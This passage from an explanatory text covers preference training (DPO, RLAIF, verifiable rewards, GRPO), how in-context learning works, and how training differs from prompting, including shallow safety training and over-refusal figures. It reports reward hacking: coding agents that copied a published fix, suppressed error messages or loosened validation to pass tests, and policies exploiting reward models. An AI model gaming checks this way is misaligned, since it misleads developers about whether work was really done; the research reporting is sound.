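PPO keeps four networks in play: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs only the first two. Rafailov and colleagues got there by solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. One can therefore put it into the pairwise loss and train the policy on the comparisons directly:

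$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now acts as its own reward model. An answer's implied reward is high if the policy gives it more probability than the reference model did. Suppose a rater preferred the refund reply to the replacement reply, and $\beta$ is 0.5. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the gap between the two replies' implied rewards is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the refund reply's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the replacement reply's from 0.5 to 0.25, the gap becomes 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41.

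Each pair's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the wrong outcome. Here that probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly gradually lose their influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat PPO on controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and single-turn dialogue, though they tested only models with up to 6 billion parameters.

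In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is right and there is enough data. With limited data they can differ, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers. If the refund reply fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and the replacement from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss would drop to 0.37, lower than in the first case, even though the preferred reply had become half as likely. The freed probability would go to vouchers and to replies nobody had compared. PPO would be more likely to catch this, because the policy would start producing those replies and the reward model would score them.

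For a similar reason, *Rufus-Air* (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so that the reward would apply to what the policy was currently writing rather than to a fixed set of old answers. Rafailov and colleagues had recognised part of this problem. When a preference dataset comes from another model, they recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference model is at least familiar with that kind of text.

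### AI raters

The pairwise loss does not require a human rater. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a developer gives a language model a prompt, two answers and a written criterion, such as which answer is less harmful, and records which answer it picks. These comparisons can train a reward model or be used directly in DPO. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, people then contribute mainly the criterion.

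A developer can also have a model grade answers during training instead of using stored comparisons. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing this for tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek replaced the kind of reward model that outputs only a number with the policy itself, which reasons about each answer before scoring it against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its answering. DeepSeek says this made scoring very robust and needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. But because the same weights are used to write and grade answers, a misconception that affects an answer may well affect its grade.

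AI raters are cheap and can apply one criterion to millions of answers, but they may not be consistent. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on its latest models, the Chinese company Xiaomi considered using a language model to judge whether an input triggers a particular software bug. The model's verdict on the same input changed from run to run, so Xiaomi replaced it with a program that compares the crash report with the expected one.

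Consistent judgements aren't enough either, because several judges can agree on a criterion that misses the point of the task. In Xiaomi's office-work tasks, models grade the parts of the result that a program can't check. Disagreement between repeated judgements helped Xiaomi find ambiguous criteria. Xiaomi also had another model examine sample attempts to find criteria that rejected valid work or accepted incomplete work. Human raters can also share mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to share far more.

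### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, so training needs no raters or reward model. The objective can stay the same. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests, and it maximises the usual reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, but the reward is +1 if the prediction matches the test result and −1 if it doesn't.

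Verma prefers verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them. A program gives the same score every time with little computation, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason for choosing RLVR over RLHF. Every training prompt had an automatic correctness check, so the developers could avoid a reward model whose noise might swamp the training signal. This is a serious concern if, as the agreement figures for InstructGPT suggest, even a perfect predictor of a rater's choice would be wrong between 16% and 27% of the time.

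DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, using simple rules to reward correct answers and the required format. It avoided neural reward models because it found that the policy might exploit them in large-scale training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs this reasoning from DeepSeek's January 2025 report. When DeepSeek went on to train R1, it added a rule-based reward for keeping to one language, to reflect human preferences. This slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to read.

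These projects mostly use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. GRPO does without PPO's value model. Instead, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing its reward with the group's average. In Xiaomi's basic version, with 16 attempts per prompt, 4 passes and 12 failures give an average reward of 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and Xiaomi leaves such groups out of training. GRPO also works with a learned reward, so it can be used with human ratings as well as automatic checks.

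Automatic checks have gaps too. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, some agents that were supposed to repair a bug in an old version of a program instead downloaded a newer version and copied the published fix, which passed the tests. Tests also can't distinguish good code from bad code that works. When Xiaomi trained on test results alone, its models increasingly learned to suppress error messages and loosen validation checks. So even in coding, where verifiable rewards work best, Xiaomi added a model to judge the successful attempts against each other and shift credit towards the better ones.

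Using a learned reward where a program could have scored the answers has worked better than DeepSeek's experience might suggest. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports training a policy on a mixture of mathematics and chat prompts, with one reward model scoring both. The policy kept its gains in mathematics and got most of the available gains in open-ended conversation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek objected to using learned rewards in large-scale training, which gives a policy far more opportunity to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

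### What current models use

According to technical reports from 2026, laboratories have kept the outline of the InstructGPT procedure but replaced many of its parts. DeepSeek fine-tuned a separate copy of V4 for each of several domains, then trained each copy with GRPO, using rules and tests where possible and its rubric-based grader elsewhere. It then merged more than ten of these specialists into one model by *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The training minimises the KL divergence from the student to the specialists. This is similar to RLHF, since maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$.

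Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 with a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then one large reinforcement learning run using GRPO. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13% and general tool use 12%, and the rest covered cybersecurity and following the context. For open-ended design work, a grader scored each website or slide against a rubric, then compared all the attempts at the same request and rewarded the clearly stronger ones. This is much like how OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers, except that a model did the ranking during training.

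Xiaomi's published objective has no KL penalty to pull the policy back towards its starting point. Its optimum is therefore the one approached as $\beta$ goes to zero, with all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. The objective does clip updates, but loosely, initially letting a token's probability ratio range from 0.2 to 5, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for InstructGPT. Xiaomi adjusted these limits during training to stop the policy's output from becoming too uniform or too random.

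*Rufus-Air* still uses RLHF in something close to its original form, with a borrowed reward model and an added penalty for long answers. At the other extreme, Mellum 2's developers used only verifiable rewards in two separate reinforcement learning runs, one for a version that answers directly and one for a version that reasons first.

These developers all publish their recipes, and they may not be typical. Google and Anthropic disclose too little about how they train Gemini and Claude to allow a comparison. In the published recipes, people now do less of the rating than they did for InstructGPT. Human judgement enters earlier, through rubrics, tests and the choice of tasks, or indirectly, through a reward model that someone else has trained.

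## How can a model learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, in-context learning does not change the model's weights. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how it works. Some compete, while others describe the same process at different levels of detail.

### What attention does with a few-shot prompt

Suppose the support company wants a base model to name the right remedy for each complaint. It writes three demonstrations and then the new message:

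```
The mug arrived cracked → refund
These shoes are the wrong size → replacement
The lamp was smashed in its box → refund
My plates arrived in pieces →
```

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the context and update it layer by layer. In each layer, *attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

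An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the head scores every token so far by comparing its key with the current token's query. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the head adds up the tokens' values in those proportions.

Suppose that at the last arrow one head scores each "refund" 2 and "replacement" 0, and that every other token scores too low to matter. The shares are then 47% for each "refund" and 6% for "replacement". About 94% of the information the head passes on comes from the two "refund" tokens, and later layers can turn that information into a higher logit for "refund".

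The three matrices are weights and stay the same for every prompt, but the scores and values depend on the text, so fixed weights can produce new behaviour. If the company changes "refund" to "voucher" in its demonstrations, the same head passes on information about vouchers. This does not yet explain why a network trained only to predict text would have heads that give high scores to the right tokens.

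### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that most in-context learning comes from a simple copying rule: if token B followed token A earlier in the context, predict B after the next A. Two attention heads in different layers implement this rule. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. In a later layer, an *induction head* compares the current token with that information to find the token that followed it earlier, attends to that token, and raises that token's logit.

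Say a customer's message mentions a "Halden lamp" and later reads "the Halden". The vector for the earlier "lamp" records that "Halden" came just before it, so the induction head attends to "lamp" and makes it more probable as the next word. This works for any two tokens, even if they never occurred together in pretraining.

Exact repetition can't solve the company's task, because none of the demonstrations mentions plates. But Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model also matched looser patterns. In one test, each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a digit that labelled the type of pair. "April frog" and "June lion", for example, were both labelled 0. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. A similar head could connect the broken plates with the cracked mug.

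To test the idea more broadly, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models, which can't combine heads from two layers, never learned much from context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough for the copying rule, one-layer models improved too.

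They also removed induction heads from small models after training. In models with only attention layers, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not repeat the test on their large models, so the evidence there is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together. Their measure of in-context learning is also quite different from accuracy on a task with a few demonstrations.

### Function vectors

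In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for a part of the model's computation that represents the task itself. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes a way to find attention heads that carry information about a task demonstrated in the prompt. The researchers first recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated the task. Next they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompts no longer showed the task properly. They then replaced one head's output on these prompts with its recorded average. If this made the correct answer much more probable, the head was carrying information about the task. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects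 and called the sum a *function vector*.

Adding this vector to the model's internal state made the model perform the task even without demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks:

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled answers | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
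| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so these figures are relative to its few-shot performance. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed sentences of the form "The word ... means" with the opposite of the given word 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

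In the company's prompt, such heads would condense the three demonstrations into a vector for "name the remedy", and later layers would apply it to the plates. This account fits the findings that the heads attend mostly to the demonstrations' answers and that adding the vector in the last few layers has little effect. The second finding suggests that the vector triggers further processing and doesn't contain the answer itself.

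The experiment shows where the model holds information about the task, but not how the heads extract it from the demonstrations. The model could also already do the tasks, which mostly involved turning one word into another. A single vector seems less likely to be able to hold a returns policy with time limits and exceptions.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Heads that score highly as one type often score fairly highly as the other, so removing induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse.

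In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads harmed it badly. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had the greater effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Copying works well for predicting names and phrases that recur in a long text, but a few-shot task requires applying a rule to a new input.

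Induction heads may still be a step towards function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and that no head changed in the other direction. Induction heads also remain important for predicting sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), when induction heads were removed, performance on artificial token sequences fell to chance level in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped severely in a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

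### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) bases its explanation on what a model must do in pretraining. Most documents keep to one subject and one form. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality and then an occupation often follow the name. A model predicts such a document better if it can infer from the first few sentences what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call the kind of document a *latent concept* because the text never states it. A few-shot prompt is an unusual document, but a model can infer in the same way what the prompt's demonstrations have in common.

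Written as a formula, with "task" for the latent concept,

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The prediction is an average of the predictions under each possible task, weighted by the probability of that task given the prompt. To update a task's odds using Bayes' rule, we take its odds before any demonstrations and multiply them by how many times more likely each demonstration is under that task than under the alternatives.

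Suppose the odds that a text like the company's prompt is about naming remedies are initially 1 to 9, and that each demonstration is four times likelier if it is. Three demonstrations multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. They become 64 to 9, which is a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. If "refund" has a probability of 0.9 under the intended task and 0.1 otherwise, the prediction changes as follows:

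| Demonstrations | Odds of the intended task | Probability of the intended task | Probability of "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 35% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 61% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 80% |

On this view, the model can already deal with broken plates, and the demonstrations only need to show it which of its abilities to use.

The optimal RLHF policy has the same form, with the reference model's probabilities as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood of the demonstrations. A demonstration that is four times as likely under the intended task as under another multiplies the odds of the intended task by four. When $\beta = 1$, a reward advantage of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ does the same for the odds of one answer over another. But RLHF reweights answers rather than tasks, and it stores the result in the model's weights, whereas a prompt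 affects only a single request.

Xie and colleagues tested their explanation on a small artificial corpus with five concepts, each a different random process for generating tokens. Transformers trained on it predicted better with more demonstrations in the prompt and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training corpus had only one concept, so there was nothing to infer, and when the prompts came from concepts that weren't in the corpus.

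The theory predicts the failure on new concepts, but its main limitation is that it can't explain how a model learns a task absent from the pretraining data. Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the prompt's task is among those in the data. Later versions drop some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one by Jeon and colleagues, in which the error from not yet knowing the task is at most $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of possible tasks and $\tau$ is the length of the context. Going from a thousand possible tasks to a million only doubles this limit, so a context twice as long is enough to offset the increase.

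Real models also depart from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model draws the next example from its own predictions and adds it to the prompt. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's prediction should stay the same on average, because the made-up example contains no new evidence. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this condition, called the martingale property, and concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. The calculation with odds is therefore best treated as an approximation of how demonstrations add up, not as a description of what the network computes.

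### Gradient descent without new weights

Fine-tuning learns from examples by gradient descent, and a transformer may do something similar while it reads a prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single attention layer without the softmax can reproduce one step of gradient descent on a regression problem.

In the simplest case, we want to predict $y$ from $x$ with the rule $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$, and the two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The average of 1 × 2 and 2 × 4 is 5, so one gradient step on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.4, sets $w$ to 0.4 × 5 = 2. For a new input of 3, the rule then predicts 6.

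Attention can get there without calculating $w$. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one, which gives scores of 3 and 6, and uses the scores to add up the earlier answers: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6 again. With $x_q$ for the new input and $N$ for the number of examples, the two calculations are

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i x_i\right) x_q \;=\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

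The two sides differ only in where the brackets go. On the left, the examples change a weight before it is applied to the new input. On the right, the new input is the query, the earlier inputs are the keys and the earlier answers are the values.

von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training actually leads to this solution. They trained an attention layer without softmax on many random regression problems, and its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step, even on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. This is good evidence for networks trained on regression. It is much weaker evidence for models trained on text, and von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

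Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made a more general argument that also covers attention with softmax. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer at the current token without the demonstrations, and $a'$ its output with them. The MLP that follows begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix $W$. In the simplest case, we could delete the demonstrations and get the same output by changing $W$ to $W + M$, where

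$$M = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $M$ by $a$ confirms this, because the product is $W(a' - a)$, the missing term. $M$ has rank 1, so the demonstrations have the same effect as the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

However, the model never computes this adapter, and each token would need a different one. As the model reads more of the prompt, one can write the changes in $M$ as a series of gradient steps, but Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of any series of added changes. Their formula holds for every prompt, even in a network with random weights. It therefore shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a weight change, but not why a trained model's implicit change is useful.

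In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a related equivalence for models with a squared-error loss, a linear final step and fixed features. In these models, adjusting the parameters to the context and letting the context guide the model while its parameters stay fixed both amount to kernel ridge regression, which predicts by combining known examples according to their similarity to the new one. Language models don't meet these conditions, since they are trained with a different loss and each layer changes the features that the next one receives.

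Of these explanations, function vectors have the most direct evidence in real language models, because adding or removing them changes what the model does. The gradient-descent account has the firmest mathematical basis but the weakest connection to how models process text. Neither rules out the latent-task view, since a function vector could well be how a model stores its estimate of the task.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

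A model could complete the company's prompt correctly just by recognising a familiar task, since shops often refund goods that arrive broken. But if the company uses its own codes, K7 for a refund and Q2 for a replacement, the model has to learn their meanings from the demonstrations because they aren't in the pretraining data.

Early experiments suggested that recognition accounts for much of in-context learning. In 2022 Min and colleagues gave models demonstrations with random labels, and these still improved performance, according to *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). Even with wrong answers, demonstrations show the model what kind of input to expect, that each message gets a one-word remedy, and which remedies exist.

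Correctly pairing inputs with answers often matters too. In Todd and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations with shuffled answers raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1% of its few-shot performance. On these tasks, format and the range of possible answers accounted for about a third of the benefit, and correct pairing accounted for the rest.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that the demonstrations called positive reviews negative and vice versa. Small models largely kept to the ordinary meanings, while large ones followed the demonstrations more often. The Bayesian calculation may explain why flipped labels are difficult. If the initial odds of the flipped task are 1 to 999, five demonstrations that are each four times as likely under it as under the ordinary task raise its probability to only 51%. With initial odds of 1 to 9, the same five would raise it to 99%.

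Researchers can test a model's memory and its ability to learn from context separately by training a small network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. To test learning from context, they showed the network four images from each of two classes and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random each time, so that memorised labels would not help. To test memory, they used the original labels but left the relevant character out of the context.

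Networks that were good at one test were usually poor at the other, and did reasonably well at both only when the frequencies of the characters were heavily skewed in a particular way. Deeper transformers relied more on context and less on memory. The conflict is less obvious in large language models, which can both recall facts and follow new patterns, but it shows that whether a transformer learns from context depends on its training data.

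### What newer models can learn in context

Akata and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on randomly generated functions. A prompt contained up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs with a little noise, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. They compared its errors with those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, and a rule that copies the output of the nearest earlier input. They gave the regression the type of function in advance, so its error was close to the lowest possible.

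The models' errors generally approached those of the statistical method as the number of examples grew, and were well below those of the copying rule. The models must therefore have done more than find the most similar demonstration. Pretraining can't have included these functions, although the models had surely seen plenty of numerical data with similar patterns. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model showed no clear further gain.

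Akata and colleagues also found that the models' predictions fitted jagged functions better than smooth ones. This was partly an effect of the method, because the same test also made predictions from a smooth statistical model look jagged. But fine-tuning on smooth functions made the models' predictions smoother, and so did reinforcement learning. Training therefore also affects in-context learning, by changing which patterns a model is biased towards before it is given any demonstrations.

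Prompts can also hold far more demonstrations than they could with GPT-3. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) report in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that by 2024 several groups, including Agarwal and colleagues, had found that hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations could improve results on difficult datasets. Extra demonstrations should help most when the first few leave the task unclear. Three are enough to show that the company wants the name of a remedy, but it might take hundreds to show how the remedy depends on the price, the purchase date and the customer's history.

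Lampinen and colleagues put whole datasets of invented facts into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The names and many of the words were made up, so the model couldn't answer from memory. After reading thousands of short descriptions of fictional celebrities in one dataset, it almost always picked the right name for a description, even when the text had given the name first. But they found that facts interfered with each other as the context grew, so for their largest datasets they included only an eighth of the documents. A model may therefore not use all 500 of the company's examples equally well, even if they fit in a modern context window.

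### Why order and format matter

The order of the demonstrations can greatly affect a model's accuracy. It wouldn't matter if the model followed Bayes' rule exactly and the demonstrations were independent, because multiplying the evidence from each one gives the same result in any order. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four demonstrations and tested a small transformer on all 24 orders of each set. Accuracy varied by 10–40% between orders of the same set, much as Zhao and colleagues had found with GPT-3 in 2021.

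The order of the demonstrations matters partly because a token can only attend to the tokens before it. The model processes each demonstration using only that demonstration and the text before it, so moving one changes its vectors and those of everything after it. In the company's prompt, the demonstration about the shoes comes after one about a refund. If it came first, the model would process it without an earlier example showing that the words after the arrows are remedies.

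Format matters because a few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text. In a biography, an occupation often follows a nationality, but in a prompt that matches names with nationalities, an unrelated person's name follows "German". These joins between demonstrations are improbable under any concept the model learned in pretraining, and they can obscure the evidence inside the demonstrations. Xie and colleagues proved that, in their setting, in-context learning succeeds with enough demonstrations if each one provides more evidence about the task than the joins take away. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence per join.

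The effect can be large. Suppose an unusual separator makes each of the company's demonstrations only twice as likely under the intended task, instead of four times. Three demonstrations then give odds of 8 to 9, a probability of 47% instead of 88%, and the company would need six to reach 88%. A strange format can even make a few demonstrations worse than none. In some of Xie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell after the first demonstrations and recovered as they added more. Brown and colleagues had found similar cases with GPT-3.

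The model's representation of the task seems to carry over between prompt formats, though less reliably. Todd and colleagues took function vectors from prompts in one format and added them to prompts in 20 others. Without demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, compared with 57.5% in the original format. The results also varied far more across formats.

Xie and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the problem. A developer can fine-tune the model on text in the format of a prompt, so that the format is less unusual to it. A developer can also adjust the model's output to correct for answers that the prompt makes more likely whatever the question, as Zhao and colleagues did. Most of these measurements come from GPT-3 and small research models, and later assistants trained on many kinds of prompts may be less sensitive. The company can easily check this by holding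 back some of its 500 questions and trying several orders and formats on them.

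## What does training change that a prompt does not?

A prompt affects only the requests that include it, while training affects every later request, including kinds that nobody considered during training. If a company trains a model on 500 apologetic support replies, the model may also start apologising in job advertisements. To undo this, the company has to go back to a saved copy of the old weights or, if it used LoRA, remove the adapter.

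A prompt can have the same effect on a given output as a change to the weights, so the only difference could in principle be that the effects of training persist. To find out what else training does, researchers have compared models' outputs, existing skills and weights before and after it.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The chat version answered 1,000 requests, always writing the most probable next token. At each position in an answer, Lin and colleagues gave the base version the same request and the chat version's answer so far, and checked how highly the base version ranked the token that the chat version wrote next.

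On average, 77.7% of the tokens the tuned model chose were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Lin and colleagues called the remaining tokens *shifted*. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two of them tuned without RLHF, only 5–7% of tokens were shifted. These were mostly words that conveyed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Words that carried facts usually weren't shifted. In an answer about dogs, for instance, "Chihuahua" was already the base model's first choice. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

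Lin and colleagues saw this as strong support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023 after getting good results from LIMA, a model they had fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. If the hypothesis is right, a good prompt should achieve much the same as tuning, and Lin and colleagues reported that a prompt with three examples closed much of the gap.

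However, these percentages overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model predicted each token from the chat version's preceding text instead of its own. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model is likely to continue with the facts. Without that opening, it might have produced another question instead. If the two models agreed on each token independently with probability 0.777, the base model would choose the same first ten tokens only 8% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the disagreements are concentrated at the start.

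Counting tokens also treats each one as equally important. Suppose the base model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 3% of the time, the tuned model does so 97% of the time, and the two models are identical after the first token. The KL divergence is 3.27 nats, all of it at the first token. In a 200-token answer, only one token has shifted and the average divergence is under 0.02 nats per token, but the model has gone from almost always complying to almost always refusing.

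The hypothesis holds up better for knowledge than for skills. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmark scores before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Scores barely changed on MMLU and GPQA, which largely test knowledge, but rose significantly in instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Some of this gain may come from bringing out abilities the base model already had, but getting better at mathematics is more than a change of style.

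### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied the same concentration of changes at the start of an answer in refusals. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then started the answers of base models, which had received no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models write the rest. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B.

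Pretraining data contains many refusals, so a base model can already continue one. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making the model start with a refusal, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it often does little more. They measured the KL divergence between base and tuned models along harmful answers and found most of it in the first few tokens. Further into the answer, the tuned model's predictions were much closer to the base model's. Such a model has little protection if its answer begins by complying with a harmful request.

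Neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF does much to teach the model to recover once it has begun a harmful reply. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and they would hardly ever begin a harmful reply and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes, and once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that could teach it to switch to a refusal.

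Safety training can also affect later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues extended its effect to later tokens by training a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the difference between harmful and harmless text becomes clearer in a model's internal state as an answer gets longer. The information needed for a late refusal therefore seems to be available, even when training hasn't connected it to the model's output.

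The experiment with refusal openings leaves out the harder part of the task, which is deciding when to refuse. A developer who put "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of every answer would have a safe and useless model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, compared prompts and training on this decision, using Qwen3 models that had already been through post-training. They let the models look up safety rules with a tool, first through a prompt alone and then after further training. These are the averages for the 8-billion-parameter model:

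| Version | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Short reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| Prompted to use the rules tool | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuned to use the tool | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% |

The prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Reinforcement learning removed most of these refusals because it rewarded the model for answering harmless requests as well as for handling harmful ones safely.

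The comparison is somewhat biased towards training, because the model that graded the final answers also supplied rewards during training, and the harmless training prompts came from a larger version of one of the tests, OR-Bench. On the other four tests of mistaken refusals, the average rate was 2.6% without a safety prompt, 10.5% with the prompted tool and 4.1% after training. Training still led to far fewer mistaken refusals than the prompt did, but slightly more than using no safety prompt.

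### What a model forgets

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, whereas a prompt can do this only for the requests that include it. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an *alignment tax*. Their models got worse at reading comprehension, translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. To reduce the tax, they mixed pretraining text into PPO, and labellers liked the answers no less.

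However, reinforcement learning does not generally cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, both methods used the same prompts. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Changing the training settings can often improve the new skill while weakening old ones, or the reverse, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

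Scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

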